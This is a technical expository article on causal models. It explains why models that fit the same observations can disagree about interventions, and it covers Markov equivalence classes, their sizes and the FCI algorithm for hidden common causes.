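# Causal models that fit the same observations but disagree about interventions

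## Observing, intervening and three models of one data set

A causal model describes mathematically which variables in a system influence which others, and how. It predicts both what an observer will see if nobody interferes with the system and what will happen if somebody changes part of it. Two models can make identical predictions about observations but different predictions about interventions. This matters when people use observational data to answer questions about interventions, as in much of medicine, economics and social policy. It also matters for AI systems that learn from recorded data.

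The geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first causal diagrams in the 1920s, and statisticians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have built on them since. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, explains that the laws of probability do not determine how a distribution should change when outside conditions change. Someone could know the exact joint probabilities of every symptom and disease and still not know whether suppressing a symptom would cure the disease.

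### Equations that run in one direction

The *observational distribution* is the set of joint probabilities of the measured variables when nobody interferes with the system. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that generates such a distribution. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give each variable one equation:

V := f(parents of V, N)

The parents of V are its direct causes among the variables in the model. The noise term N stands for everything else that affects V, and the model includes a probability distribution for the noise. Here the noise terms of different variables are independent, so a common cause of two variables has to appear in the model as a separate variable, even if nobody can measure it. Some writers let the noise terms depend on one another.

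The sign := marks an assignment, so its direction matters. In Pearl's example, a disease of severity x causes a symptom of severity y, with y = βx + u. Algebra allows us to rewrite this as x = (y − u)/β, but read causally, the rewritten equation would mean that the symptom causes the disease.

A *causal graph* shows the same structure without the numbers. It has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The graphs here are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), so no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The descendants of X are the variables that can be reached by following arrows forward from X. Pearl stresses that the assumptions in a graph lie mostly in its missing arrows. Where an arrow is missing, the modeller assumes there is no direct influence, whereas an arrow only allows for one, which may turn out to be large or small in the data.

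An *intervention*, do(X=x), sets X to the value x from outside the model. It replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas level depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob on high and the igniter pressed, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If an intervention then sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays high because changes pass only forward along the arrows.

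All this assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same, a property called autonomy or modularity. This assumption can fail. For example, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, mention treatments that alter how patients behave or report their outcomes. Changing such a treatment also changes the equation for the outcome.

### Which independences a graph implies

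Two variables are independent given a third if, for an observer who already knows the third, learning one of them gives no further information about the other. The *causal Markov condition* connects such facts to the graph: given its parents, each variable is independent of everything that is not its descendant. An equivalent statement is that the observational distribution breaks into one factor per variable:

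P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

Every acyclic model with independent noise satisfies this condition. To find all the independences that follow from it, one traces the paths between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and then checks how the arrows meet at each variable M along the way.

- Chain, A → M → B. Information passes between A and B until the observer knows M, which blocks the path.
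- Fork, A ← M → B. The same holds: A and B are dependent because of M, and knowing M blocks the path.
- Collider, A → M ← B. The path is blocked to begin with, and learning M, or any descendant of M, opens it.

Conditioning on a collider can make independent variables dependent. Two fair coins are independent, but once a truthful witness reports at least one tail, if one coin is a head, the other must be a tail. If a set of variables C blocks every path between A and B, then C *d-separates* them, and A and B are independent given C in any distribution that a model with this graph can generate.

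The chain and the fork are a simple example of the problem because they imply the same independence, even though A influences M in the chain and M influences A in the fork.

### From seeing to doing

Since do(X=x) replaces the equation for X and nothing else, its effect on the product above is simple: delete the factor for X and set X to x in the factors that remain. Wang and colleagues use a job-training programme to show how this works. Let X record whether a person enrols, Y whether the person later finds work, and L the person's education and motivation, which influence both. The observational distribution is P(l) P(x | l) P(y | x, l). If an outside authority decides who enrols, the middle factor disappears:

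P(l, y | do(x)) = P(l) P(y | x, l)

Summing over the values of L gives the *adjustment formula*:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₗ P(y | x, l) P(l)

The ordinary conditional probability looks much the same, but its weights are different:

P(y | x) = Σₗ P(y | x, l) P(l | x)

People who chose to enrol are more motivated than average, so a comparison that weights by P(l | x) reflects that difference in motivation. The adjustment formula instead weights each level of motivation by its share of the whole population, P(l). It requires both enrolled and unenrolled people at every level of L, since otherwise there would be no data for estimating some values of P(y | x, l).

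When the model contains all the common causes, adjusting for the parents of X always gives the correct effect of X on Y. Other sets also work if they satisfy Pearl's *back-door criterion*, which requires that the set contain no descendant of X and block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X. Because analysts use the graph to choose what to adjust for, an analyst with the wrong graph can apply the formula correctly and still get the wrong answer.

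### Three models of one table

Suppose X records whether a person exercises and Y whether the person sleeps well, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A very large survey finds P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. These numbers determine the whole observational distribution. X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.4, both 0 with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1, so P(Y=1) = 0.5.

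In the **forward model, X → Y**, a fair coin sets X. Y then copies X with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the opposite value. This model reproduces the table.

In the **reverse model, Y → X**, a fair coin sets Y, and X copies Y with probability 0.8. The chance that both are 1 is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the data, and similar calculations match the other three cells.

In the **common-cause model**, X ← H → Y, neither X nor Y influences the other. A hidden variable H, perhaps a job with regular hours, is 1 or 0 with equal probability. X equals H with probability 0.9, and Y, independently, equals H with probability 0.875. X and Y agree when both equal H or both differ from it, which has probability 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. Since the model treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.4 and both 0 with probability 0.4, so this model also reproduces the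 table exactly.

Suppose an intervention makes everyone exercise, written do(X=1). In the forward model, the equation for Y is unchanged and its input is 1, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.8. In the reverse model, the intervention removes the equation by which sleep determined exercise, but the same coin flip still sets Y, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5.

The common-cause model also gives 0.5 for the intervention. If H were observed, the adjustment formula would average over it using its population weights, giving 0.5 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.5. Observing that a person exercises raises the probability that H is 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, so the average becomes 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. The difference between 0.8 and 0.5 comes entirely from the association between exercise and H.

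| Model | P(Y=1) after seeing X=1 | P(Y=1) under do(X=1) | P(Y=1) under do(X=0) | P(X=1) under do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reverse | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Common-cause | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A bigger survey would not help distinguish the models. If X and Y match for 800 of 1,000 people and differ for the other 200, each model assigns that particular record the probability 0.4⁸⁰⁰ × 0.1²⁰⁰. The three likelihoods would also be equal for any other record of any length. A Bayesian who began by giving each model a probability of one third would still give each one third after a billion observations. Pearl contrasts ordinary statistical priors, whose influence tends to fade as the sample grows, with prior causal assumptions, whose influence remains substantial at any sample size. Software that picks the model with the highest likelihood will still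 return one, but Weichwald and Peters warn that in such a tie the choice may depend on starting values, the optimisation method or numerical precision.

Experimental data could help distinguish the models. If a researcher assigned exercise by lottery, the forward model would predict good sleep in 80% of those told to exercise, while the reverse and common-cause models would both predict 50%. To distinguish those two, a researcher would have to intervene on sleep.

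### Four kinds of agreement

Calling two causal models "equivalent" might mean at least four things. Even in small examples, two models can be equivalent in one sense but not in another.

Two fully specified models, including their numerical values, are *observationally equivalent* if they give the same observational distribution. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) defines this equivalence relative to a chosen set of variables, so we can compare the common-cause model, which contains H, with two models that do not. All three are observationally equivalent relative to X and Y.

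*Markov equivalence* is a relation between graphs and doesn't depend on the probabilities in the models. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. This holds when they directly connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders among those whose two parents are not directly connected. X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent, since neither implies any independence. But models on Markov equivalent graphs need not be observationally equivalent. For example, a forward model in which Y copies X with probability 0.8 and a reverse model in which X copies Y with probability 0.9 produce different tables.

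The converse also fails, as an example from Bongers and colleagues shows. Let N₁ and N₂ be independent fair coins with values +1 and −1. Both models set X := N₁, but the first sets Y := X × N₂ and the second sets Y := N₂. In both, Y is a fair coin independent of X, so the observational distributions are identical, yet only the first model's graph has an arrow from X to Y. The example requires N₂ to be perfectly fair, because with any bias in N₂, X would affect Y in the first model.

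Two models *agree on all interventions*, or are interventionally equivalent, if they give the same distribution after every possible intervention on every set of variables. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so such models are also observationally equivalent. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) shows that two models with independent noise are interventionally equivalent if they share both a graph and an observational distribution over all the variables in the graph, including unmeasured ones. So if every variable is measured and two models with independent noise share an observational distribution but disagree about an action, their graphs must differ (leaving aside combinations of causes that never occur).

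Two models that agree on every intervention can still disagree about counterfactuals, as the two coin models above do. Suppose X and Y both came out +1, and we ask what Y would have been had X been −1. The answer is −1 if Y := X × N₂, but +1 if Y := N₂. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) ranks agreement on such counterfactual questions as strictly stronger than interventional equivalence. Interventional equivalence is enough for choosing between actions by their expected results.

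*Agreement on one particular effect* is a much weaker requirement. The reverse and common-cause models agree that exercise has no effect on sleep but disagree about the effect of sleep on exercise. Weichwald and Peters give a similar pair of models with three variables. Both produce the same bell-shaped observational distribution and agree about every intervention on Z₃, but the arrow between Z₁ and Z₂ points in opposite directions. Setting Z₁ to 3 leaves the average of Z₂ at 0 in one model and moves it to 1.5 in the other.

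Someone making a single decision may need only this last kind of agreement, and identifiability builds on it. A quantity is *identifiable* if it takes the same value in every model compatible with the data distribution and the stated assumptions. Given the exercise table and no assumptions, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is not identifiable, because 0.8 and 0.5 are both possible. If we assume that sleep does not influence exercise and that the two have no common cause, it is identifiable and equals 0.8. It is also identifiable, with a value of 0.5, if we assume instead that exercise does not influence sleep.

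## Which graphs imply the same independences, and how many there are

A survey that measures only exercise and sleep cannot show which influences the other. When a third variable is measured too, the pattern of independences sometimes determines the direction of an arrow. Suppose that there are no hidden common causes and that the data are faithful to the true graph, meaning that they contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. An analyst with unlimited data could then list every conditional independence among the variables. Usually several graphs imply exactly that list, and together they form an *equivalence class*.

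### The Verma–Pearl theorem

Verma and Pearl (1990) proved in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that DAGs on the same variables are Markov equivalent exactly when their adjacencies and their v-structures match. Two variables are *adjacent* if an arrow joins them in either direction, and a *v-structure* is a collider A → C ← B in which A and B are not adjacent.

An arrow between A and B is a path that no conditioning set can block. If no arrow joins them, conditioning on the parents of both makes them independent. An analyst can therefore use data to find the adjacent pairs, which are those that no conditioning set makes independent.

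V-structures can also be detected from independences. Suppose A and B are not adjacent but both are adjacent to C, and the analyst has found a set of variables that makes A and B independent when conditioned on. By the rules for blocking paths, the set must contain C if C is the middle of a chain or a fork, and cannot contain C if C is a collider. The analyst can therefore identify a collider by checking whether C is in the set. This check cannot distinguish between the two directions of the chain and the fork, because the set contains C in all three cases. If A and B are adjacent, no set makes them independent, so the check cannot be used.

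The harder half of the theorem is that two graphs with the same adjacencies and v-structures imply the same independences. Verma and Pearl proved this by showing that every open path in one graph has a corresponding open path in the other.

### A chain of three variables

In a larger version of the exercise survey, X again records exercise and Y good sleep, and Z records whether the person concentrates well the next day. Each variable is 1 for half of the people. Y matches X with probability 0.8, whatever the value of X, and Z matches Y with probability 0.9, whatever the value of Y. X and Z are independent given Y, and there are no other independences. Z therefore matches X with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

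The adjacent pairs are X and Y, and Y and Z. Two arrows can point in four combinations. The collider X → Y ← Z would make exercise and concentration independent in the population as a whole, which contradicts the 0.74. The other three graphs all fit, because Bayes' rule converts the factors of one into the factors of another:

P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y) = P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y) = P(z) P(y | z) P(x | y)

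These products are the factorizations for the chain X → Y → Z, the fork X ← Y → Z and the reverse chain X ← Y ← Z. The products all equal the same distribution, but the three graphs predict different results for interventions.

| | X set to 1: P(Y=1), P(Z=1) | Y set to 1: P(X=1), P(Z=1) | Z set to 1: P(X=1), P(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain X → Y → Z | 0.8, 0.74 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Fork X ← Y → Z | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 |
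| Reverse chain X ← Y ← Z | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.74, 0.9 |
| Observing the value instead (all three graphs) | 0.8, 0.74 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.74, 0.9 |

Someone who wants to concentrate better would draw a different conclusion from each graph. In the chain, both exercise and sleep help. In the fork, only sleep helps. In the reverse chain, neither does, because concentration influences sleep and sleep influences exercise. An experiment on sleep would distinguish all three graphs, but an experiment on exercise could not distinguish the fork from the reverse chain.

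Now suppose instead that Z records whether the bedroom is quiet, and that exercise and quiet both improve sleep. The graph is the collider X → Y ← Z. Exercise and quiet are independent in the whole population but dependent among people who sleep well. No other graph has these adjacencies and this v-structure, so the collider is alone in its class and the data determine every arrow. Z thus helps establish that exercise influences sleep, even though Z is independent of exercise. The effect of exercise on sleep is P(y | x), and forcing people to sleep well would change neither their exercise nor the noise in their bedrooms.

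### Essential graphs and Meek's rules

An *essential graph* summarises a class. It has an arrow wherever an edge points the same way in every member, and a plain line wherever the edge's direction differs between members. The essential graph of the chain is X — Y — Z, while that of the collider is the collider itself.

An essential graph often contains arrows that are not part of any v-structure. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) gives the example of a graph whose only v-structure is 2 → 4 ← 3, where 4 is also adjacent to 5 and 6. An arrow from 5 or 6 to 4 would create a v-structure inconsistent with the data, so every member of the class must contain 4 → 5 and 4 → 6. All the other lines can point either way.

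Meek (1995), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, turned this kind of reasoning into a complete procedure. The analyst first draws a line between every pair of variables that no set separates, then adds the arrows of the v-structures, and then applies three rules until none of them adds anything:

1. If A → B and B — C, and A and C are not adjacent, draw B → C. The opposite arrow would create a new v-structure at B.
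2. If A → B → C and A — C, draw A → C. The opposite arrow would close a loop.
3. If A has plain lines to B, C and D, with C → B and D → B, and C and D are not adjacent, draw A → B. With B → A instead, the only way to avoid loops would be to draw C → A and D → A, and those two arrows would form a new v-structure.

Meek proved that these rules find every arrow the members share. Any line still plain at the end points one way in some members and the other way in others. A fourth rule is needed only when the analyst has outside knowledge of some arrows, for example from the order of events in time.

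The direction chosen for one plain line can restrict the choices for another. The two lines in X — Y — Z allow four combinations of arrows, but the collider X → Y ← Z belongs to a different class, leaving three.

### Reversing one arrow at a time

Chickering (1995), in *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*, gave another description of the classes, based on which single arrows can be reversed without leaving the class. An arrow X → Y is *covered* if Y's parents are exactly X and X's parents. Reversing an arrow produces an equivalent DAG if and only if the arrow is covered.

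Reversing X → Y changes the v-structures or creates a cycle if X and Y have different parents, apart from X itself. Suppose Y has another parent W that is not a parent of X. If W and X are not adjacent, X → Y ← W is a v-structure, and the reversal destroys it. If X → W, the reversal creates the cycle X → W → Y → X. If instead X has a parent W that is not a parent of Y, the reversal creates a new v-structure, W → X ← Y.

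Chickering also proved that a series of such reversals connects any two members of a class, with one reversal for each arrow on which they differ. In the chain X → Y → Z, the arrow X → Y is covered because neither variable has another parent. Y → Z is not covered, because X is a parent of Y but not of Z. Reversing X → Y gives the fork X ← Y → Z, in which Y → Z is covered. Reversing that arrow gives the reverse chain X ← Y ← Z. Methods that search for the best-fitting class still use this result, including the one in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025).

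All members of a class therefore share a property if reversing a single covered arrow always preserves it. Chickering used this to show that equivalent graphs over discrete variables need the same number of parameters. With yes/no variables, the chain, the fork and the reverse chain each need five probabilities, while the collider needs six. Standard model-selection scores such as the Bayesian information criterion take the best log-likelihood a graph can achieve and subtract a penalty based on its number of parameters. Members of a class tie on both terms, so preferring models with fewer parameters doesn't help choose between them.

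Whether Markov equivalent graphs tie in likelihood depends on which equations the models allow. Two graphs could imply the same independences and still differ in the distributions they can produce. Heckerman and Geiger (1995), in *Likelihoods and Parameter Priors for Bayesian Networks*, call two graphs *distribution equivalent* with respect to a family of models if each can produce every distribution the other can. They describe two common families in which Markov equivalent graphs are always distribution equivalent.

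In the *unrestricted discrete* family, each variable has finitely many values and its probabilities can depend on its parents in any way. Bayes' rule then gives the new probabilities after each reversal, as it did for the chain.

In the *linear Gaussian* family, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent bell-shaped noise. Let X have variance 1 and let Y := X + N, where N also has variance 1. The reversed model X := 0.5Y + M, where M has variance 0.5, produces the same joint distribution. M is uncorrelated with Y, and uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so M is independent of Y, as the reversed model requires.

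Restricting how each variable depends on its parents can make it possible to distinguish Markov equivalent graphs. Heckerman and Geiger mention models of yes/no variables in which each parent shifts the log odds of its child by a fixed amount, regardless of the other parents. Take four such variables A, B, C and D, with an arrow from each earlier letter to each later one. The arrow C → D is covered, so reversing it gives a Markov equivalent graph. In the reversed graph, D has only A and B as parents, and each would have to shift the log odds of D by a fixed amount after averaging over C. They usually don't, so the reversed graph usually cannot fit the data exactly. A large sample could then favour one direction, but that conclusion would depend on the assumption about log odds being correct.

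### Counting the members of a class

An essential graph also shows how to count the members of its class. Deleting all the arrows leaves separate connected pieces made of plain lines. The lines in each piece can be directed without regard to the other pieces, as long as they create no loop and no new v-structure, so the size of the class is the product of the counts for the pieces. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Counting and Sampling Markov Equivalent DAGs with Applications* (Wienöbst, Bannach and Liśkiewicz, 2022) gives an example with six variables. One piece joins three variables in a row, like X — Y — Z, and has three permitted orientations. The other is a single pair, which has two, so the class has 3 × 2 = 6 members.

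The largest class on n variables consists of the complete graphs, in which every pair of variables is adjacent. Each ordering of the variables gives one complete graph, with all arrows running from earlier to later variables, so there are n! of them. A v-structure requires two non-adjacent variables, so none of these graphs contains one, and they are all equivalent. With ten variables the class has 3,628,800 members. Complete graphs imply no independences, so without restrictions on the equations they can fit any data set.

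Counting is harder for other graphs. Trying every orientation of a piece can take time that grows as fast as n!, and until recently the best general methods still took exponential time in the worst case. Wienöbst and colleagues found an algorithm whose running time grows only as n⁴ and which can also draw members of a class at random with equal probability. They also proved that counting becomes intractable, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, if background knowledge fixes some of the arrows, even though this makes the class smaller.

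### Average sizes, and why they mislead

With three variables it is easy to list all the classes.

| Adjacent pairs | Number of classes | Graphs in each class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 3 | 2 |
| Two, without a v-structure | 3 | 3 |
| Two, with a v-structure | 3 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 6 |

Three variables give 25 graphs in 11 classes, an average of about 2.3 graphs per class. Gillispie and Perlman (2001), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes for up to ten variables with a program that took about 2,250 hours of computing time. Ten variables give roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes, which average 3.73 graphs each. About 99% of the classes contain 24 graphs or fewer. More than a quarter contain a single graph, and these graphs make up about 7% of all graphs. For this 7%, observations determine the whole graph, assuming faithfulness and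 no hidden common causes.

The average barely grows, rising by about 0.025 between eight and nine variables and by about 0.012 between nine and ten. Gillispie and Perlman extrapolated to a limit of about 3.75. Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, quote an estimate of about 3.94 from simulations, though the exact counts fit the lower figure better.

Averaging over classes understates the size of a typical graph's class, because larger classes contain more graphs. For a graph picked at random from the 25 three-variable graphs, the expected class size is 79/25, or about 3.2, compared with the 2.3 above. Schmid and Sly proved that this larger average also stays below a fixed bound, however many variables there are. They also proved that the share of graphs that are alone in their class approaches a positive constant as the number of variables grows.

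These results are less encouraging for learning causes from observations than they sound, because they depend on drawing graphs uniformly, with every possible DAG equally likely. Almost all DAGs are dense. For a fixed order of the variables, each pair either has an arrow or does not, and most of the resulting graphs contain about half of the possible arrows. With 100 variables, that means nearly 2,500 arrows, and a typical variable has a direct causal link to about 50 others.

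Chickering's condition explains why graphs like this have small classes. An arrow can be reversed on its own only if the two variables it joins have the same parents, ignoring the arrow itself. Suppose each of 20 earlier variables could be a parent of either one, with a coin flip deciding each case. The two sets of parents then match with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Reversible arrows therefore occur mainly near the start of the order, where there are few possible parents. Complete graphs are denser still but have the largest class, because every earlier variable is a parent of every later one, so consecutive variables always have matching parents. A graph with half of its possible arrows has many non-adjacent pairs, and therefore many v-structures.

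### Sparse graphs have large classes

In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) argue that useful causal graphs of the real world are probably sparse, and they study random graphs with fewer arrows. Their procedure includes each possible arrow with probability p and starts again if the result contains a loop. Setting p = 1/2 gives the uniform draw that Schmid and Sly analysed, and a smaller p gives a sparser graph.

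In their proof, they look for arrows that can be reversed independently of one another. They start with the variables that have no parents, which they call sources, and then consider the variables whose parents are all sources. If one of these variables, W, has a single parent, V, then V has no parents and W has no others, so the arrow V → W is covered and can be reversed.

A graph with many reversible arrows may still belong to a small class, because reversing one arrow can fix the direction of another. The essential graph of a 100-variable chain has 99 plain lines, but the class has only 100 members, because the choice of the variable where the arrows begin determines every direction. Jahn and colleagues avoid this by choosing arrows that share no endpoints. Reversing V → W changes the parents of only V and W, so every other arrow in the collection stays covered. The k chosen arrows can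 therefore be directed in 2ᵏ ways, all in the same class. If 100 variables form 50 separate pairs, each joined by an arrow, the class has 2⁵⁰ members, about 10¹⁵.

It remains to show that sparse random graphs contain many such arrows. When p is small, there are many sources and many variables with exactly one source as their parent. These parents are scattered widely enough that few of the arrows share an endpoint. For values of p from 6/n up to somewhat below 1/log n, Jahn and colleagues proved that, with probability approaching 1 as n grows, the class has at least

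2^(c · (1/p) / log²(1/p))

members, where c is a positive constant. If each variable has a roughly constant number of neighbours as the system grows, 1/p is proportional to n, and the size of the class grows almost exponentially with the number of variables.

The theorem describes a trend but gives no useful estimate for data sets of ordinary size. The constant in the proof is about 1/2,400, and with a million variables and p = 6/n, the formula guarantees less than one disjoint reversible arrow. Actual classes may be far larger, and Jahn and colleagues call for numerical studies of small graphs at different densities, which exact counting algorithms make practical. In the meantime, the average of fewer than four graphs per class is a poor guide to the ambiguity in any field where most variables have few direct causes.

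### Cycles and hidden common causes

Jahn and colleagues also dropped the other two assumptions behind the small averages, that causation never runs in a loop and that there are no hidden common causes. In both settings they found very large classes even when graphs are drawn uniformly at random.

If the graphs may contain cycles, the expected size of a class grows at least exponentially with n. A cycle of three or more variables can be reversed without changing the independences the graph implies, provided each arrow entering the cycle from outside is moved to point at the variable one step earlier in the original cycle. A random graph contains a number of non-overlapping cycles proportional to n, and each can run in either direction, so again the possibilities multiply.

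Cyclic models, however, can constrain the data in ways beyond the independences they imply. *Characterizing Distribution Equivalence and Structure Learning for Cyclic and Acyclic Directed Graphs* (2019) shows that in linear Gaussian models, acyclic graphs that imply the same independences can produce the same set of distributions, but some cyclic graphs that imply the same independences can produce different ones. A count based on independences alone therefore overstates how many cyclic graphs fit the same observations.

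A two-headed arrow, A ↔ B, means that A and B have an unmeasured common cause. *Identifying and estimating sparsest representations of linear Gaussian causal models* (2026) shows that allowing such arrows gives the three-variable chain five equally sparse representations instead of three. The two additional graphs are X ↔ Y → Z and X ← Y ↔ Z.

Jahn and colleagues proved that for a uniformly drawn acyclic graph on n variables with two-headed arrows, the expected class size is at least 2 raised to a power proportional to n². The total number of such graphs is also 2 raised to a power of that order, so the expected class size grows as fast as possible, up to the constant in the exponent.

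The proof uses a pattern of three variables, A → B → C with B ↔ C. Adding a direct arrow A → C changes no independence, because no conditioning set separates A from C even without it. A and C are dependent through the chain A → B → C unless we condition on B, and conditioning on B opens the path A → B ↔ C, where B is a collider. Random graphs contain many copies of this pattern that share no arrows, and each copy can include or omit its direct arrow independently of the others.

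So once hidden common causes are possible, equivalent graphs can have different adjacencies. This matters in practice because the direct arrow determines whether changing A would still affect C if someone held B fixed. Jahn and colleagues suggest that classes may be smaller for *maximal ancestral graphs*, which always have an edge between two variables that no set can separate. But they show that, under the uniform distribution, each graph of this type corresponds on average to a super-exponential number of the more detailed graphs.

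## Hidden common causes

When exercise and a quiet bedroom both improve sleep, and a survey measures all three, the independences in the data are enough to identify both as causes of sleep, provided there are no hidden common causes. If hidden common causes are possible, the same independences also fit a system in which exercise and sleep share one hidden cause, quiet and sleep share another, and neither exercise nor quiet influences sleep. Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2012), in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, use this structure to show that an algorithm that ignores hidden causes can report two false causes. Even when hidden causes are possible, the independences still rule out any influence of sleep on exercise or quiet.

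### Dropping a variable

A set of variables that satisfies the causal Markov condition can stop satisfying it when an analyst drops one. In the common-cause model X ← H → Y, X and Y are independent given H, as the condition requires. Without H, the graph has no arrows, because neither X nor Y influences the other. The condition would then require X and Y to be independent, but they match for 80% of people. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (Spirtes, Meek and Richardson, 2013) gives a similar example and assumes only that some larger set, which may include unmeasured variables, satisfies the condition.

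An analyst could make the graph fit by adding a false arrow from X to Y. In larger systems even false arrows may not help, as an example with the same structure as one from Colombo and colleagues shows. Suppose that exercise improves sleep, stress disturbs both sleep and diet, and food prices affect diet:

exercise → sleep ← stress → diet ← prices

Nobody measures stress, so the data cover only exercise, sleep, diet and prices. Exercise and sleep stay dependent whatever other measured variables we condition on, as do sleep and diet, and diet and prices, so a DAG needs an arrow between each of these pairs. The arrow between sleep and diet must point at sleep because exercise and diet are independent, but it must also point at diet because sleep and prices are independent. No DAG on these four variables therefore implies exactly these independences. A two-headed arrow, sleep ↔ diet, meets both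 requirements.

### What the edge marks mean

A *mixed graph* shows only the measured variables. Besides ordinary arrows, it can contain two-headed arrows for hidden common causes. This keeps the number of candidate graphs finite, whereas there are potentially infinitely many DAGs with hidden variables (Richardson, Evans and colleagues, 2017, *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*).

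The rules for blocking paths stay the same, except that a variable is now a collider if both neighbouring edges on the path have an arrowhead at it. M is therefore a collider in A → M ↔ B as well as in A → M ← B. With this definition of a collider, d-separation is called *m-separation*.

*A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Zhang, 2012) defines an *ancestral graph* as a mixed graph with no directed loops in which, if A ↔ B, no chain of arrows leads from A to B or from B to A. A further condition concerns plain lines, which represent selection. The graph is *maximal* if, for every pair of variables with no edge between them, some set of variables m-separates the pair. Each DAG with hidden variables corresponds to exactly one maximal ancestral graph, but many DAGs share the same one.

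A maximal ancestral graph omits some information. If A influences B and they also have a hidden common cause, the graph contains only A → B. An arrow may also represent indirect influence. Jahn and colleagues used the pattern A → B → C with B ↔ C to show how large these classes are. For this pattern, the maximal ancestral graph contains A → C even if A influences C only through B.

Several maximal ancestral graphs can imply the same independences. A *partial ancestral graph* (PAG) summarises them, much as an essential graph summarises a class of DAGs. A mark is an arrowhead or a tail if all the members agree on it, and a circle if they do not. Without selection bias, the common edges have these meanings:

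| Edge | Meaning | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | A influences B, and B does not influence A | Whether the influence is direct, and usually whether they also have a hidden common cause |
| A ↔ B | Neither influences the other, and they have a hidden common cause | What the hidden cause is |
| A o→ B | B does not influence A | Whether A influences B, they have a hidden common cause, or both |
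| A o–o B | No set of measured variables separates them | Which influences the other, if either does, and whether they have a hidden common cause |

### The FCI algorithm

The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI), which Peter Spirtes and colleagues developed in the 1990s, finds the PAG from a list of independences. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), FCI still assumes faithfulness and correct test results, but it allows hidden common causes. Suppose exercise and a quiet bedroom independently improve sleep, and sleep improves concentration. Colombo and colleagues describe FCI in five steps, which work as follows on this example.

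1. Join every pair of variables with an o–o edge. Test each pair for independence, conditioning on larger and larger sets of neighbours. When a test finds independence, delete the edge and record the set. Exercise and quiet are independent without conditioning on anything, and each is independent of concentration given sleep. Three edges remain, all attached to sleep.
2. Find the colliders. Sleep is not in the set that separates exercise from quiet, so both of their edges get an arrowhead at sleep. It is in the set that separates exercise from concentration, so it is not a collider between those two.
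3. Test the remaining pairs again with wider sets. When there are hidden causes, separating two variables may require conditioning on a variable adjacent to neither. FCI uses the colliders from step 2 to choose the candidates. In this example, no further edges disappear.
4. Reset all marks to circles and find the colliders again, because step 3 may have deleted edges. Here the result is the same as before.
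5. Apply orientation rules until nothing changes. The edge from exercise has an arrowhead at sleep, so by the reasoning of Meek's first rule the edge to concentration cannot have one there too. The mark must therefore be a tail, so sleep influences concentration. Causes do not run in loops, so the other end gets an arrowhead.

The output is exercise o→ sleep ←o quiet, with sleep → concentration. *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (Mani, Spirtes and Cooper, 2012) calls this pattern a *Y structure* and shows that it also rules out a hidden common cause of sleep and concentration. If such a cause H existed, sleep would be a collider between exercise and H. Conditioning on sleep would then make exercise and concentration dependent, but in the data they are independent given sleep.

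The effect of sleep on concentration therefore equals the ordinary conditional probability. If 90% of good sleepers concentrate well, then 90% of people would concentrate well if everyone slept well. The circles mean that the effects of exercise and quiet on sleep remain uncertain. The argument is weaker in a finite sample, because a test could miss the slight dependence that a weak hidden cause would produce.

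If the survey does not measure quiet, FCI still deletes the edge between exercise and concentration, but sleep is not a collider, so no orientation rule applies. The output is exercise o–o sleep o–o concentration. Zhang added rules to FCI and proved that, with these rules, every circle left at the end is a tail in some member of the class and an arrowhead in another, so no algorithm could learn more from the same independences.

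FCI can also be slow. Colombo and colleagues found step 3 infeasible when the candidate sets contain more than about 30 variables. They developed a faster version that skips the tests in that step. Its causal conclusions are still correct given unlimited data, but it sometimes orients fewer edges.

### Constraints that are not independences

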